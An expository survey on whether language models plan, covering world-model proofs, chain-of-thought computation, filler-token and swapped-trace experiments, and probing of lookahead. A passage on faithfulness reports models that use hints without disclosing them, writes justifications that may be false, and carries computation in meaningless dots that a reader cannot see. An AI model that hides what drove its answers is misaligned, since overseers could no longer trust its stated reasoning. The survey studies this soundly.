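Later systems have the language model do more of the work. In *Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (2025), a game-playing agent, the model writes out its reasoning, then uses its current understanding of the rules to predict, in plain sentences, the next state and reward for each candidate action. A reasoning model might do all of this in a single text, describing the state, following one option, then giving it up and going back to another. RAP makes that more plausible, but its experiments tested separate prompts controlled by a program, so they can't show that it happens.

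### What a capable agent must contain

Richens and colleagues reason from an agent's behaviour without examining its internals. They assume an environment with a finite number of states, in which the agent can get from any state to any other and the probabilities of each action's outcomes never change. The agent has at least two actions, sees the whole state, and always acts the same way given the same history and goal. Its goals are sequences of subgoals, such as "reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher". A goal may also allow alternative sequences, and its depth $n$ is the number of subgoals in the longest one.

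They also assume a minimum level of competence. For every goal $\psi$ up to depth $n$, the agent $\pi$ must satisfy

$$P(\psi \mid \pi) \ \ge\ (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi'} P(\psi \mid \pi')$$

where $\delta$ is its failure rate relative to the best possible agent. With $\delta = 0.1$, it succeeds at least 90% as often as the best agent would.

The proof estimates the probability of each outcome from the agent's choices between two goals. Suppose pulling the book spills the coffee 30% of the time, and the agent can always refill the cup and put it back. The agent must pull the book ten times, and its first action commits it to one of two goals: at most $r$ spills, or more than $r$. When $r$ is 2, the best agent chooses "more than 2", which has a 62% chance. When $r$ is 3, it chooses "at most 3", which has a 65% chance. An observer who sees only these choices can infer from the switch that the spill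 rate is about 30%. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome recovers the whole transition function.

An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, so the recovered probability $\hat{P}$ can differ from the true one, $P$. Richens and colleagues prove that

$$|\hat{P} - P| \ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For an outcome with a 30% chance, a failure rate of $\delta = 0.1$ and goals of depth 51, the error is at most about 0.10. With $\delta = 0.9$ and a depth of 501, the limit is about 0.09, so longer goals can make up for a high failure rate. But for an outcome with a 1% chance, the limit at depth 51 and $\delta = 0.1$ is 0.02, twice the probability itself, so a competent agent needn't have learned about a rare accident at all.

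The result also doesn't cover agents that pursue only immediate goals. Richens and colleagues prove that we can learn nothing about the probabilities from the behaviour of even a perfect agent of this kind.

Language models usually sample their output, so they don't always act the same way, and they rarely see the whole state. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, drops the assumptions that the agent is deterministic and sees the whole state, provided $\delta$ is below one half. But as Cifuentes points out, the goals still refer to the true states, so an agent can reach a goal without being able to tell that it has. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, even a perfect agent need not have a model of the underlying world. A language model told to make the tests pass, and judged by the test report, is much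 closer to that second situation.

The competence assumption is harder to meet. The proof needs only a small family of betting goals, but the agent must perform nearly optimally on them, at considerable depth. Good scores on exams or coding tasks don't show that it can. Richens and colleagues relaxed this requirement in their experiment. They trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions, and every agent failed completely at some goals. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents mastered deeper goals. This is encouraging, but the environment was very small.

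The formal argument assumes that the agent can always return to a state it has left, because the proof depends on revisiting the same state many times. This assumption fits physical settings poorly, since an agent can refill a cup but can't unbreak it. It fits a computer that restores itself from a snapshot much better. The argument therefore applies least well to irreversible actions, where foreseeing the consequences matters most.

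The theorem's conclusion may well hold even where its assumptions don't. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) extracted world models from agents trained to move a simulated arm, using the agents' estimates of how much reward each action would eventually bring. Across networks of different sizes, better agents had more accurate models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between performance and model error. A controller trained on an extracted model did nearly as well as possible on kinds of goal the original agent had never practised. However, these agents learned by acting, and none was a language model.

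Even if every assumption held, LeCun could still reply that Richens and colleagues prove only that a world model exists in the agent's behaviour, not that the agent uses it to plan. A reactive policy trained to copy a perfect planner would pass the betting test without simulating anything when it acts. The theorem also considers only the agent's behaviour, so it can't show whether the chain of thought contributes anything.

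### Language models as a special case

Dubois wants to get rid of the contrast between language models and world models altogether. He fits a language model into the usual formalism by choosing the parts as follows:

$$S = V^*, \qquad A = V, \qquad T(s,a) = s \cdot a$$

A state is any finite sequence of tokens from the vocabulary $V$. The only action is to choose the next token, which the transition function $T$ appends to the sequence. The language model supplies the policy, which is the probability of choosing each token. On this view, chain of thought extends the planning horizon by adding steps, but a state is still a sequence of tokens.

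The mathematics is correct but proves very little. Dubois acknowledges that the transition is trivial and that everything of interest is in the policy. Random typing fits the same formalism. If the model writes "the cup stays upright", the next state in Dubois's sense is the old text plus those words, and this prediction is right even if the cup tips over and the coffee spills. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) distinguishes the space of texts from the space of environment states, which the formalism does not do, and treats text as indirect evidence about the environment.

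Dubois's stronger evidence comes from inside the models. A network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello learned to represent the full board in its hidden states, where a probe could read it with over 99% accuracy. He concludes that tokens are only "the interface, not the representation", so LeCun's criticism of token prediction is misdirected. The Othello result counts against the idea that training on sequences of symbols can't produce a representation of the state. But Richens and colleagues reserve the term "world model" for something that predicts what actions do, and they explicitly exclude representations of the current state.

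His other thesis is that language models and LeCun's JEPA lie on a continuum. He orders models by what they predict: the next token, several tokens at once, a summary of the text to come, the model's own next hidden state, and finally the state of an environment after an action. Some systems already combine elements of both. Zidan and colleagues describe Coconut, which reasons in vectors instead of words, and LCDrive, a driving system that alternates between proposing actions and predicting their results with a learned world model.

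Dubois himself says the last step, to JEPA, is the hard one. The earlier methods can all learn from roughly $10^{13}$ tokens of internet text, while JEPA needs recordings that show which action led to which result, and he estimates that about $10^9$ such samples are available. He also accepts that long physical simulations need the JEPA end of the scale, and that the kind of planning LeCun wants is beyond current language models. He therefore disagrees with LeCun less than the paper's opening suggests, mostly about whether to achieve that planning by extending language models or by starting again.

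### Planning by degrees

If world models can be better or worse, so can planning, and whether chain of thought is planning may not be a good yes-or-no question. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that a world model needn't capture every aspect of its environment. A model might predict well two steps ahead but badly at ten, or be good at predicting changes to a file system and bad at predicting what happens in a kitchen.

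Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, give this view a mathematical form. They prove that an imperfect agent whose choices depend only on the goal and the current state can't keep its failure rate below any fixed limit on all goals, however deep. (A language model also takes the history into account, so the proof doesn't strictly cover it.) They therefore look at one transition at a time. If an agent does well on goals that isolate a particular transition, its behaviour determines the probability of that transition with an error of at most

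$$\frac{1}{2(n+1)(1-2\delta)} + \frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,P(1-P)$$

for any $\delta$ below one half. In the spilled-coffee case, with depth 51 and a 10% failure rate, this comes to about 0.04, where the bound of Richens and colleagues gave 0.10. The second part doesn't shrink with depth, so a sloppy agent stays somewhat blurred however long its goals. There is a practical catch as well: the procedure that certifies a transition checks it against the true probability, so someone has to know that already.

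Lu and colleagues also explain why patchy knowledge is often enough. An online purchase may depend on logging in, choosing the right version of an item and submitting the form. An agent that predicts those steps correctly can succeed even if it is completely wrong about the rest of the site. LeCun's exception for code and mathematics is consistent with this. Researchers can measure how accurately language models predict the next state in different environments.

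Kambhampati has good reason to resist treating planning as a matter of degree. A plan with one unmet precondition fails, however good the other steps are, and an agent's average accuracy is a poor guide to whether it will get a critical step right. Allowing degrees also makes it easy to call almost anything planning, even a thermostat's response to the temperature of a room. The graded view is informative only if it specifies the domain, the number of steps and the accuracy, and still requires that the predictions affect what the model chooses.

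## Whether the gain comes from extra computation or from what the text says

If a chain of thought helps only by giving the model more passes through its layers, the content of the text should hardly matter. But wrong or irrelevant text should lead to wrong answers if the text works as a simulation. Researchers have studied this question with proofs about what transformers, the networks behind nearly all language models, can compute, and with experiments that scramble the reasoning or replace it with dots or with reasoning from another problem.

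### Why written tokens add computation

Each token a model writes adds another pass through its fixed stack of layers, and each pass can build on earlier ones. A longer question makes a 64-layer model do more computation in parallel, but still at most 64 steps in sequence before it writes anything. A written token lets the next pass start from a result that the previous pass needed all 64 layers to reach.

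*State over Tokens* (2025) distinguishes reasoning tokens, which carry the state of a computation from one pass to the next, from reasoning text, which is the same tokens as an English reader understands them. What the text means to a reader needn't match the state the tokens carry, since a model could in principle use the word "therefore" to store the number 7.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, work out what a transformer can solve when the number of written steps grows with the length $n$ of the input. They compare the transformer with a circuit, a network of simple logic gates. A circuit's depth is the number of gates a signal passes through in a row. A circuit of fixed depth can get wider as inputs grow but not deeper, much like a transformer in a single pass.

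| Written steps for an input of length $n$ | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve (a class called $\mathsf{TC}^0$) |
| About $\log n$ | Perhaps slightly more |
| About $n$ | Also anything a finite-state machine can, such as following moves between a fixed number of positions |
| Up to a fixed power of $n$ | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

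The result for transformers that write no intermediate steps comes from earlier work. For the longer chains, Merrill and Sabharwal show how a transformer can carry out one step of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, with each token it writes. The overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) states that a transformer can simulate any Turing machine if there is no limit on the length of the text.

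These proofs idealise the transformer. Merrill and Sabharwal let the precision of its numbers grow slowly with the length of the text, simplify how tokens draw on earlier tokens, and slightly change how each layer rescales its input. The claim that transformers are weaker without written steps also depends on a widely believed but unproven assumption that some problems solvable step by step cannot be solved in a fixed number of layers.

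Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, keep the numerical precision constant, which is closer to how real models work. They prove that a transformer with $T$ written steps can solve any problem that a circuit of $T$ gates can solve, provided the dimension of its vectors grows with the logarithm of the input length. All these results establish that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them.

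### A ball under five cups

Suppose a ball lies under the third of five cups, and someone swaps the cups two at a time. The model reads the list of swaps and must name the position where the ball ends up. It can do this by writing the position after every swap:

| Swap | Ball is now at position |
|---|---|
| 3 and 5 | 5 |
| 1 and 2 | 5 |
| 5 and 1 | 1 |
| 2 and 4 | 1 |
| 1 and 4 | 4 |

Each line takes one simple lookup that uses only the previous position and one swap. A list of 1,000 swaps takes 1,000 lookups, each no harder than the first.

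Without writing, the model has to get from the list to the answer in one pass. It can save rounds by merging neighbouring swaps into a single rearrangement, then merging the merged pairs, and so on. That takes three rounds for eight swaps and ten for 1,000. But the number of rounds still grows with the list, and the model has a fixed number of layers. Li and colleagues note that fixed-depth circuits are widely conjectured to be unable to combine rearrangements of five things. (Tracking one ball is no easier, because doing it for each of the five starting positions gives the whole arrangement.) With four cups or fewer, a fixed number of layers is enough in theory.

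In this game, the extra computation that helps is state tracking. The position is the state, the swap is the action, and the column of positions is a rollout as defined earlier. So a gain from extra computation can also be a gain from simulating what happens.

Serial computation may be necessary for simulating long chains of events, but it doesn't guarantee that a model simulates anything. A model can write a long serial calculation about something that has no bearing on its choice. Many consequences can also be predicted without serial work on this scale. Moving the cup off the book takes three actions, and the proofs don't rule out a 64-layer model predicting their effects in a single pass.

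### Taking the reasoning away

The earlier proofs concern what a transformer can solve perfectly. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) extends them to how often it can be right. The paper defines a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any fixed-depth circuit can reach on it. It proves that a model can't exceed this ceiling, however it was trained, if researchers replace its chain of thought with text that doesn't depend on what the chain said, such as dots or a repeat of the question.

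In the main test by He and colleagues, each move rearranges five things in one of 60 ways, and the model must name the final arrangement after a list of moves. On long lists, a model that doesn't write out the intermediate arrangements can do practically no better than guessing, which is right 1 time in 60, or about 1.7%. Small transformers that wrote out the arrangement after every move got every list right, up to the maximum of 128 moves. When He and colleagues replaced that text with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%.

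The theorem predicts this, but the models also fell to guessing level on easier kinds of rearrangement, which a single pass can solve in theory. They had learned to rely on the text, so they failed without it even when the task didn't require it. Deleting a model's reasoning can therefore exaggerate how much the task needs reasoning.

Models trained to work without any text give a better idea of the real limit. Those with two layers could track about 8 moves, those with four about 30, and those with eight about 110. Models that wrote the arrangement only after every few moves failed completely. Since four layers were enough to track about 30 moves without text, this failure probably reflects how hard longer jumps are to learn. The proofs don't rule them out.

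Without written reasoning, large models do far worse than these small, specially trained ones. A study by He and colleagues described the same problem to Qwen3 models in words, as an object turning from one orientation to another. With its full chain of thought, Qwen3-32B was right 62% of the time after four rotations and 29% after eight. With filler or no text, no Qwen3 model got above 3%, even at four rotations, which should not require more layers than the models have. Xu and colleagues found a similar problem when they asked models whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times in a sequence. Direct answers were close to random, although Li and colleagues found that one layer was enough for an equivalent task when they trained a model specifically for it. So models may need to write out their reasoning even on problems that they have enough layers, in theory, to solve without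 it.

The gap is also large on ordinary mathematics. He and colleagues let four open reasoning models finish thinking, replaced their reasoning text with filler, and made them answer at once. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, fell by 52 to 60 percentage points, to between 13% and 33%. Qwen3-32B lost 82 points on the harder 2024 AIME contest. Larger models solved more problems without their text, but the share of problems that depended on the text stayed about the same.

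Some of the damage has a simple cause, which is that a finished chain of thought usually contains the answer. When He and colleagues kept only part of Qwen3-32B's text on the 2024 AIME problems, its accuracy closely followed how often the answer had already appeared:

| Part of the text kept | Correct answers | Answer already in the text |
|---|---|---|
| First 25% | 13.3% | 15.8% |
| First 50% | 33.3% | 38.3% |
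| First 75% | 60.0% | 68.3% |

Shuffling the sentences changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points on any model and benchmark, while shuffling individual tokens lowered it as much as deleting the whole text. The order of the sentences could still have been essential for reaching the answer, because the shuffling came after the model had finished writing, when it only had to find the sentence with the answer.

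### Dots that compute

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, looked for a task on which filler tokens could replace reasoning altogether. In 3SUM, the puzzle they used, the model receives a list of numbers and must determine whether any three of them add up to zero in every column, keeping only the last digit of each column's sum. For the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the answer is yes, because 10, 73 and 27 give 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 in the first column and 0 + 3 + 7 = 10 in the second, and both sums end in 0.

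A model can divide this work among meaningless dots. At one dot, a layer adds 73 and 27 digit by digit without carrying, which gives 90, and a later layer finds that 10 completes the triple. The model handles the other pairs at other dots at the same time. At the answer token, it then only has to check whether there was a match at any dot.

A transformer with 34 million parameters solved lists of 12 numbers with 100% accuracy when it used dots. Without dots, its accuracy was 66%, close to chance, even though Pfau and colleagues trained that version for five times as many rounds.

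The model needed special training to use the dots. Half its examples contained dots, and the other half contained written reasoning that split the puzzle into independent sums, one per pair. When Pfau and colleagues used only examples with dots, accuracy on slightly longer lists stayed at about 71%, no better than when the model answered immediately. When the written reasoning was more natural, with later steps depending on earlier ones, the model failed to learn to use the dots in eight of nine runs.

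Dots also can't do everything that written steps can. Because they are fixed in advance, they allow more parallel computation but don't let one pass build on the output of the last. Pfau and colleagues point out that transformers with filler stay within the same class, $\mathsf{TC}^0$, as those that answer immediately. If the conjecture about five-cup games is right, no number of dots will let a transformer solve long ones.

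*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports that filler text such as dots helped two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, without special training. Earlier gains had appeared in specially trained models, while older commercial models such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 gained nothing from dots. On short chains of equations, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. On questions like "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?", DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 54% to about 72%. Dots, counting and the alphabet helped about equally. Scrambled sequences helped less, and filler placed before the question didn't help.

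The hidden states at the filler tokens contained the intermediate values. When Brauer and colleagues copied those states from one Mozart-type question to another, the answer changed to the source question's answer in about 13% of cases with 100 dots. The models were using the filler tokens for computation that nobody could have detected by reading the dots.

Brauer and colleagues found that filler doubled accuracy compared with no text on short problems, while He and colleagues found it very damaging compared with full written reasoning on long ones. A model can do a few extra steps while producing dots, but apparently not a whole competition proof. So in the cup example, the model could be making a real, if short, forecast of the spill while it produces the row of dots.

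### Reasoning from the wrong maze

Dots have no content. Kambhampati's group tested what happens when the text has the wrong content, in an experiment that comes closer to planning. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained small transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. The training text came from A\*, a standard search program that scores each cell $n$ by

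$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

where $g$ is the distance from the start and $h$ is an estimate of the distance still to go. The program explores the lowest-scoring cells first. Its trace lists every cell it considers, with both distances, so a correct trace really does predict where moves lead and compare the results with the goal.

Valmeekam and colleagues trained three models on 500,000 examples each. They trained the first only on mazes and their solutions, and the second on mazes, solutions and correct search traces. For the third, they swapped the traces between mazes, so that each maze came with its own correct path but the search trace of an unrelated maze.

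| Test mazes | Solutions only | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same type as in training | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Another type without loops (Kruskal) | 6.9% | 83.2% | 85.0% |
| Long corridors | 0.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| Caves with loops | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% |

Training on the swapped traces worked as well as training on the correct ones, although the resulting model never wrote a valid search of the maze it was given. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct paths then raised this model's accuracy to 99.5% on the type of maze it had trained on, but it still wrote no valid traces. In a model trained on correct traces from mazes with loops, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of correct paths that came with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

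This is the best evidence that a text can look exactly like planning without being planning. But it doesn't show why the swapped traces helped. Like the dots, they gave the model many extra passes in which it could still use the real maze. Training on traces also exposes a model to far more text about grids than training on solutions alone. And because every maze was the same size, the amount of serial computation required didn't grow, so the proofs don't rule out solving the mazes without meaningful text.

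Swapped traces helped much less when members of the same group, including Kambhampati, tried them on a different task. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) used artificial school mathematics problems in which a program can check each step. They trained models on problems of up to 15 operations and tested them on longer ones. A model that always answered zero would score about 15%.

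| Training text | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct traces | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| Traces from other problems | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| No trace | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

Here irrelevant traces were slightly worse than none. The overall score was as high as 82% only because many of the problems were short, and a model could solve most of those without any trace. On longer problems, accuracy depended on text relevant to the question. The maze result therefore doesn't hold for reasoning in general, and it seems to fail when problems require more sequential steps.

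The text still didn't have to be fully correct. Scrambling the first tenth of the sentences made the checker reject every trace, but it did no harm because the names and numbers were still there and the later sentences were intact. Even the model trained only on correct traces wrote invalid ones more often as problems got harder. On problems with 23 operations, 31.6% of its correct answers followed an invalid trace. About half of those traces parsed and had correct arithmetic but used the wrong quantity in a step, which only a comparison with the problem revealed.

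Puduppully and colleagues also question earlier claims that such models plan, which were based on the models calculating only the quantities they need. In the training problems, the question always concerned the last quantity in the chain of calculations. When the researchers asked about an earlier one, the share of correct solutions with unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7% on problems of 20 operations, mostly because the model kept calculating towards the last quantity. They take this as a failure of selective planning, which seems too strong because more than 96% of the correct solutions still had no unnecessary steps. In a version with more irrelevant facts, about 90% had none.

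### Wrong examples, then rewards for right answers

Reasoning models are usually trained on examples first and then with rewards, and the second stage may undo what bad examples taught. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, tested this with a one-billion-parameter model on GSM8K word problems. They inserted realistic mistakes into the example solutions, such as multiplying instead of dividing, and carried each mistake through the later steps.

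After training on the original examples, the model solved 43.6% of the problems within two attempts. When every example was corrupted, it solved 13.8% on average, so the content of the text mattered a great deal while the model was only imitating. Reinforcement learning then raised accuracy to about 60%, regardless of how many of the examples had been wrong. Reinforcement learning without any earlier training on examples reached only 35%.

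Eight examples of three lines each, with false sums such as 655 + 115 = 26, were enough to reach 69.3%, while eight similar examples with true sums led to only 60.9%. There is no obvious reason why a model would learn more from false sums than from true ones, so part of the difference may be due to chance variation between training runs.

Misra and colleagues conclude that models learn the form of reasoning from examples and discover reasoning that works through reinforcement learning. The form clearly helps, but higher accuracy alone doesn't establish that the model's reasoning after reinforcement learning was sound, since rewards also perfected the maze model's answers even though it never wrote a valid trace. GSM8K is more like Puduppully's problems than like mazes, so sound steps are more plausible here, but one would have to check them.

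### Whether traces report what drove the answer

A trace can be valid and still leave out the reason for an answer. Researchers call a trace faithful if it reports the factors that determined what the model did. They can test this by adding a hint to the question, seeing whether it changes the answer, and then checking whether the trace mentions it.

Chen and colleagues did this with reasoning models in 2025. According to Brauer and colleagues' summary, the models often used hints without mentioning them. In many settings they mentioned the hints they used less than 20% of the time, though considerably more often in others. A model might thus write a long explanation of why an option has the best consequences when it chose the option because of a hint.

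This is consistent with the theory, because using a hint takes almost no serial work and the model can do it within a pass, without writing anything down. But Brauer and colleagues cite an argument by Emmons and colleagues that when a task requires a chain of thought, as a long calculation does, models struggle to conceal what they are doing from someone who reads it. The text then has to carry the intermediate results, although the theorems don't require it to do so in readable English.

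This suggests that some parts of a trace about consequences deserve more trust than others. If a model works out the effects of twenty commands, those predictions probably affect the result. A closing remark such as "I chose this because it is safest" could easily be false, because choosing between two finished forecasts takes hardly any computation.

### Testing the cups game

Suppose a reasoning model writes "5, 5, 1, 1, 4" and answers that the ball is at position 4. If it wins just as many games when dots replace the numbers, it doesn't need the written positions, but it may still be tracking the ball in its hidden states. If it wins far fewer, it needed the text, perhaps only to copy the last number. Training a new model on positions from other games would show what a model can learn without relevant text, but it would show little about how the original model works.

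Changing a single number is more informative. Researchers could replace the third position, 1, with 2 and let the model continue. If it writes "4, 1" and answers 1, it is computing each state from the one before, even though the answer is wrong. If it still answers 4, it either detected the change or never relied on the written positions.

Even a perfect result would cover only the first two requirements of consequence modelling, representing the state and predicting how actions change it. The task supplies the swaps, so the model doesn't have to compare or choose actions. Testing the other requirements would take a game in which the model picks the swaps, so that changing a prediction could change its next move.

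## Whether models look ahead before they write

A model's hidden states could encode a predicted outcome before the model writes anything about it. Researchers test for this by training probes to read information out of the hidden states, or by changing a hidden state and observing the effect on the output. The two methods often give conflicting results.

### Reading a hidden state and changing it

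Rhyming couplets are a convenient test of whether models look ahead. Given the line "She felt a sudden sense of fright", a model might continue with "and hoped that dawn would end the night". The words before "night" have to lead up to it, so it would help if the hidden states already represented that word, or at least its sound, when the second line begins.

A simple probe computes

$$\text{softmax}(W H_i^k + b)$$

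where $H_i^k$ is the hidden state of token $i$ at layer $k$. Researchers fit $W$ and $b$ to examples, and softmax turns the resulting scores into a probability for each word. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, trained such probes on 1,000 couplets for three families of open models: Qwen3, Google's Gemma-3 and Meta's Llama-3. In the largest model of each family, the probe predicted the rhyming word much better from the line break than from the words after it. On ordinary text, probes that looked eight tokens ahead did no better than a guess based on word frequencies. The models therefore collect information about the rhyme at the line break, where it would be useful.

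That doesn't mean they use it. The line break comes right after the rhyme word, and its hidden state draws on the tokens before it, so it may pick up traces of "fright" that no later computation reads. To find out, Ma and Rui used activation patching. They ran a model on two first lines with different rhymes and copied one hidden state from the second run into the first:

$$H_i^k(\text{first line}) \leftarrow H_i^k(\text{second line})$$

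If the model then finishes the first couplet with the second couplet's rhyme, the copied state must have influenced the choice.

| Model | Rhyme readable at the line break | Effect of swapping the state there |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Yes | Up to 63% of couplets switch rhyme |
| Qwen3-32B | Yes | Almost none |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Yes | Almost none |

In Qwen and Llama, swapping the state of the word "fright" changed the rhyme at every layer, which indicates that these models refer back to that word rather than look ahead. In Gemma, the influence moves from the rhyme word to the line break at around layer 30. A probe alone would have suggested lookahead in all three models. The 63% figure comes from only five pairs of lines, and the rate ranged from 40% to 90% across pairs.

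Even for Gemma, the swap shows only that the line break carries information about a rhyme sound that the model uses later, not that the model had already selected "night".

### The rabbit poem

Anthropic's researchers found evidence of particular words. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024. They built a replacement model that approximates Haiku's computations with 30 million "features", many of which respond to a single recognisable thing, such as the word "rabbit". The poem experiment had four steps:

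1. They asked Haiku for a rhyming couplet and supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Haiku continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

2. Starting from "rabbit", they traced back which features had contributed to it. They expected improvisation, with sound and meaning combining only at the last word. But an important group of features was active at the line break, before the second line began. The end of "grab it" had activated features for the rhyme sound, which activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". These in turn made "rabbit" more probable at the end of the line.

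3. Because the replacement model could be wrong, they intervened in Haiku itself. They suppressed the features for the planned words and the rhyme sounds, and injected others. This strongly changed the probabilities of the last word.

4. They repeated the intervention at one token after another, suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" and adding a feature for "green" taken from another poem. It had an effect only at the line break.

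The planned word also affected the words leading up to it. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed "rabbit" in Haiku, the model ended the line with "a powerful habit" instead of "like a starving rabbit", as Nainani, Watts and colleagues recount in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025).

Next-token prediction therefore doesn't rule out lookahead, but it is unclear how common lookahead is. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. This could be because Haiku doesn't always look ahead or because their features missed some words. They also say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and that the cases they published are successes.

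It's also unclear whether Haiku was planning in the sense used here. It represented two possible endings before it chose the first word of the line, which is lookahead. To plan, it would also have to work out what kind of line each ending would give and compare those lines. The interventions show that the endings influence the line, but not that Haiku made this comparison.

### Stricter criteria and a model that improvises

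Nainani and colleagues tried to turn the rabbit experiment into a test that works on any text. They say that a model plans for a later word if one of its features meets two criteria at an earlier position:

- **Future-token encoding.** When the model's output matrix translates the feature into vocabulary scores, the later word is among the top candidates.
- **Precursor influence.** Weakening the feature at the earlier position changes the next token and at least one other token on the way, and the later word disappears from the output.

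If a feature encodes the later word but matters only just before the model writes it, they call this improvisation.

Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters, followed the carrot line with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The rhyme works, but no feature met both criteria. Features for the rhyme sound and for compulsion (as in "had to") combined at the end to produce "habit". A reader couldn't tell from the couplets alone which of the two models had looked ahead.

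They then ran the test on 60 short programming tasks that the model had solved. They found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and the test was inconclusive for the other 36. In one of the 13, the program had to sort a list of pairs by the second item, and the correct code ends with `key=lambda x: x[1]`. A feature for that final "1" was active eight tokens earlier, when the model wrote a comma. When they suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead, ended the function, and failed the task, so the comma depended on something the model hadn't written yet.

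Many cases were inconclusive because the later word already appeared in the prompt, so the feature might just reflect the prompt. In others, suppressing the feature made the model write nonsense. Nonsense would lack the later word whether or not the model had planned it, so the word's absence is weak evidence of planning.

Something that isn't a plan can also meet the criteria. One task asks for the $n$-th tetrahedral number, and the model used the formula $n(n+1)(n+2)/6$. Nainani and colleagues trace the model's plan for the "2" in this formula back to the word "find" in the instructions. That word apparently comes before the task has mentioned tetrahedral numbers, and the hidden state of a token in these models depends only on that token and earlier ones. The feature at "find" may well have affected the output, but it can't have been a plan for this formula.

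Models sometimes plan for the wrong thing. On the same task, Gemma-2-2B before instruction training had features for the correct "2" and for a minus sign that led to a wrong formula. Suppressing the minus-sign feature alone produced the right formula. This earlier version solved all 11 improvised tasks but only seven of the 13 planned ones. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction training improves planning but doesn't create it. That is plausible, though the planned tasks may have been harder.

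Planning ahead seems to improve with model size. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on simple choices, such as writing "an" instead of "a" because the next word will be "accountant", and found that larger models were better at this kind of planning. When writing couplets, the models often identified a rhyme early, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

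### Looking for the answer inside a reasoning trace

With a chain of thought, the model may instead have its answer before it starts to reason and write the reasoning to fit. *What's the plan?* (2026) points out that a model that follows a hint and then defends the hinted answer must represent that answer before it starts writing. But in that case the question supplies the answer.

Xu and colleagues looked for early answers without planting any. They trained a probe called Tele-Lens to predict the next eight tokens, the total length of the reasoning, and the final answer from a single hidden state in the trace. The probe passes the hidden state through a small trained network and then through the model's own output matrix, which stays fixed.

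Xu and colleagues used two models, Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, and 12 tasks ranging from counting puzzles and mathematics to general knowledge. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on these tasks by reinforcement learning. The trained model wrote about 1,000 characters of reasoning per problem, compared with more than 10,000 for Qwen3-32B, and did best on the three most mechanical tasks. They therefore treat its foresight as an upper limit for these tasks.

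The clearest result comes from parity, the task of judging whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times. Both models wrote out their counts as they went through the digits. The table shows the probability the probe assigned to the right answer near the end of the count.

| Digits still to count | Trained 7B model | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51% | 52% |
| 1 | 51% | 51% |
| 0 | 97% | 94% |

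With one digit left to count, the probe still predicted the answer no better than chance. The running count reveals little about the answer before the last digit, because the target digit is common. It fills 18 of the 41 places in the example that Xu and colleagues print. But the last digit had been in the question all along, so the model would have had to look only one digit ahead, and the probe detected no sign that it did.

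A probe can miss information in a form it wasn't trained to decode, but that seems less likely here because the same probe decoded the answer well as soon as the count was complete. The other mechanical tasks gave similar results. In one, the model has to determine whether a path connects two points in a network, and the answer could be decoded only once the model had written out a complete path or loop. In another, the model has to find the last digit of the largest sum it can make from a list without using two neighbouring numbers. This task is closer to planning because it involves choices, but early hidden states predicted the answer hardly better than chance.

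An early signal, which Xu and colleagues call a "gist", did appear on questions of general knowledge and common sense. One question was what is more likely to happen to trees in a drought, with "fire" among the options. This concerns a physical consequence, but the words "drought", "trees" and "fire" occur together so often that a model could choose correctly without simulating anything. On almost all tasks, the gist gave fewer right answers than the model did when it answered without a chain of thought, so it was hardly a complete solution formed before the model wrote its reasoning.

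An early signal of the gist can still be useful. Xu and colleagues let Qwen3-32B skip its reasoning whenever this signal showed very high confidence. The model skipped reasoning on 16.2% of the common-sense questions and none of the parity problems, and average accuracy across all the tasks fell by only 0.03 points.

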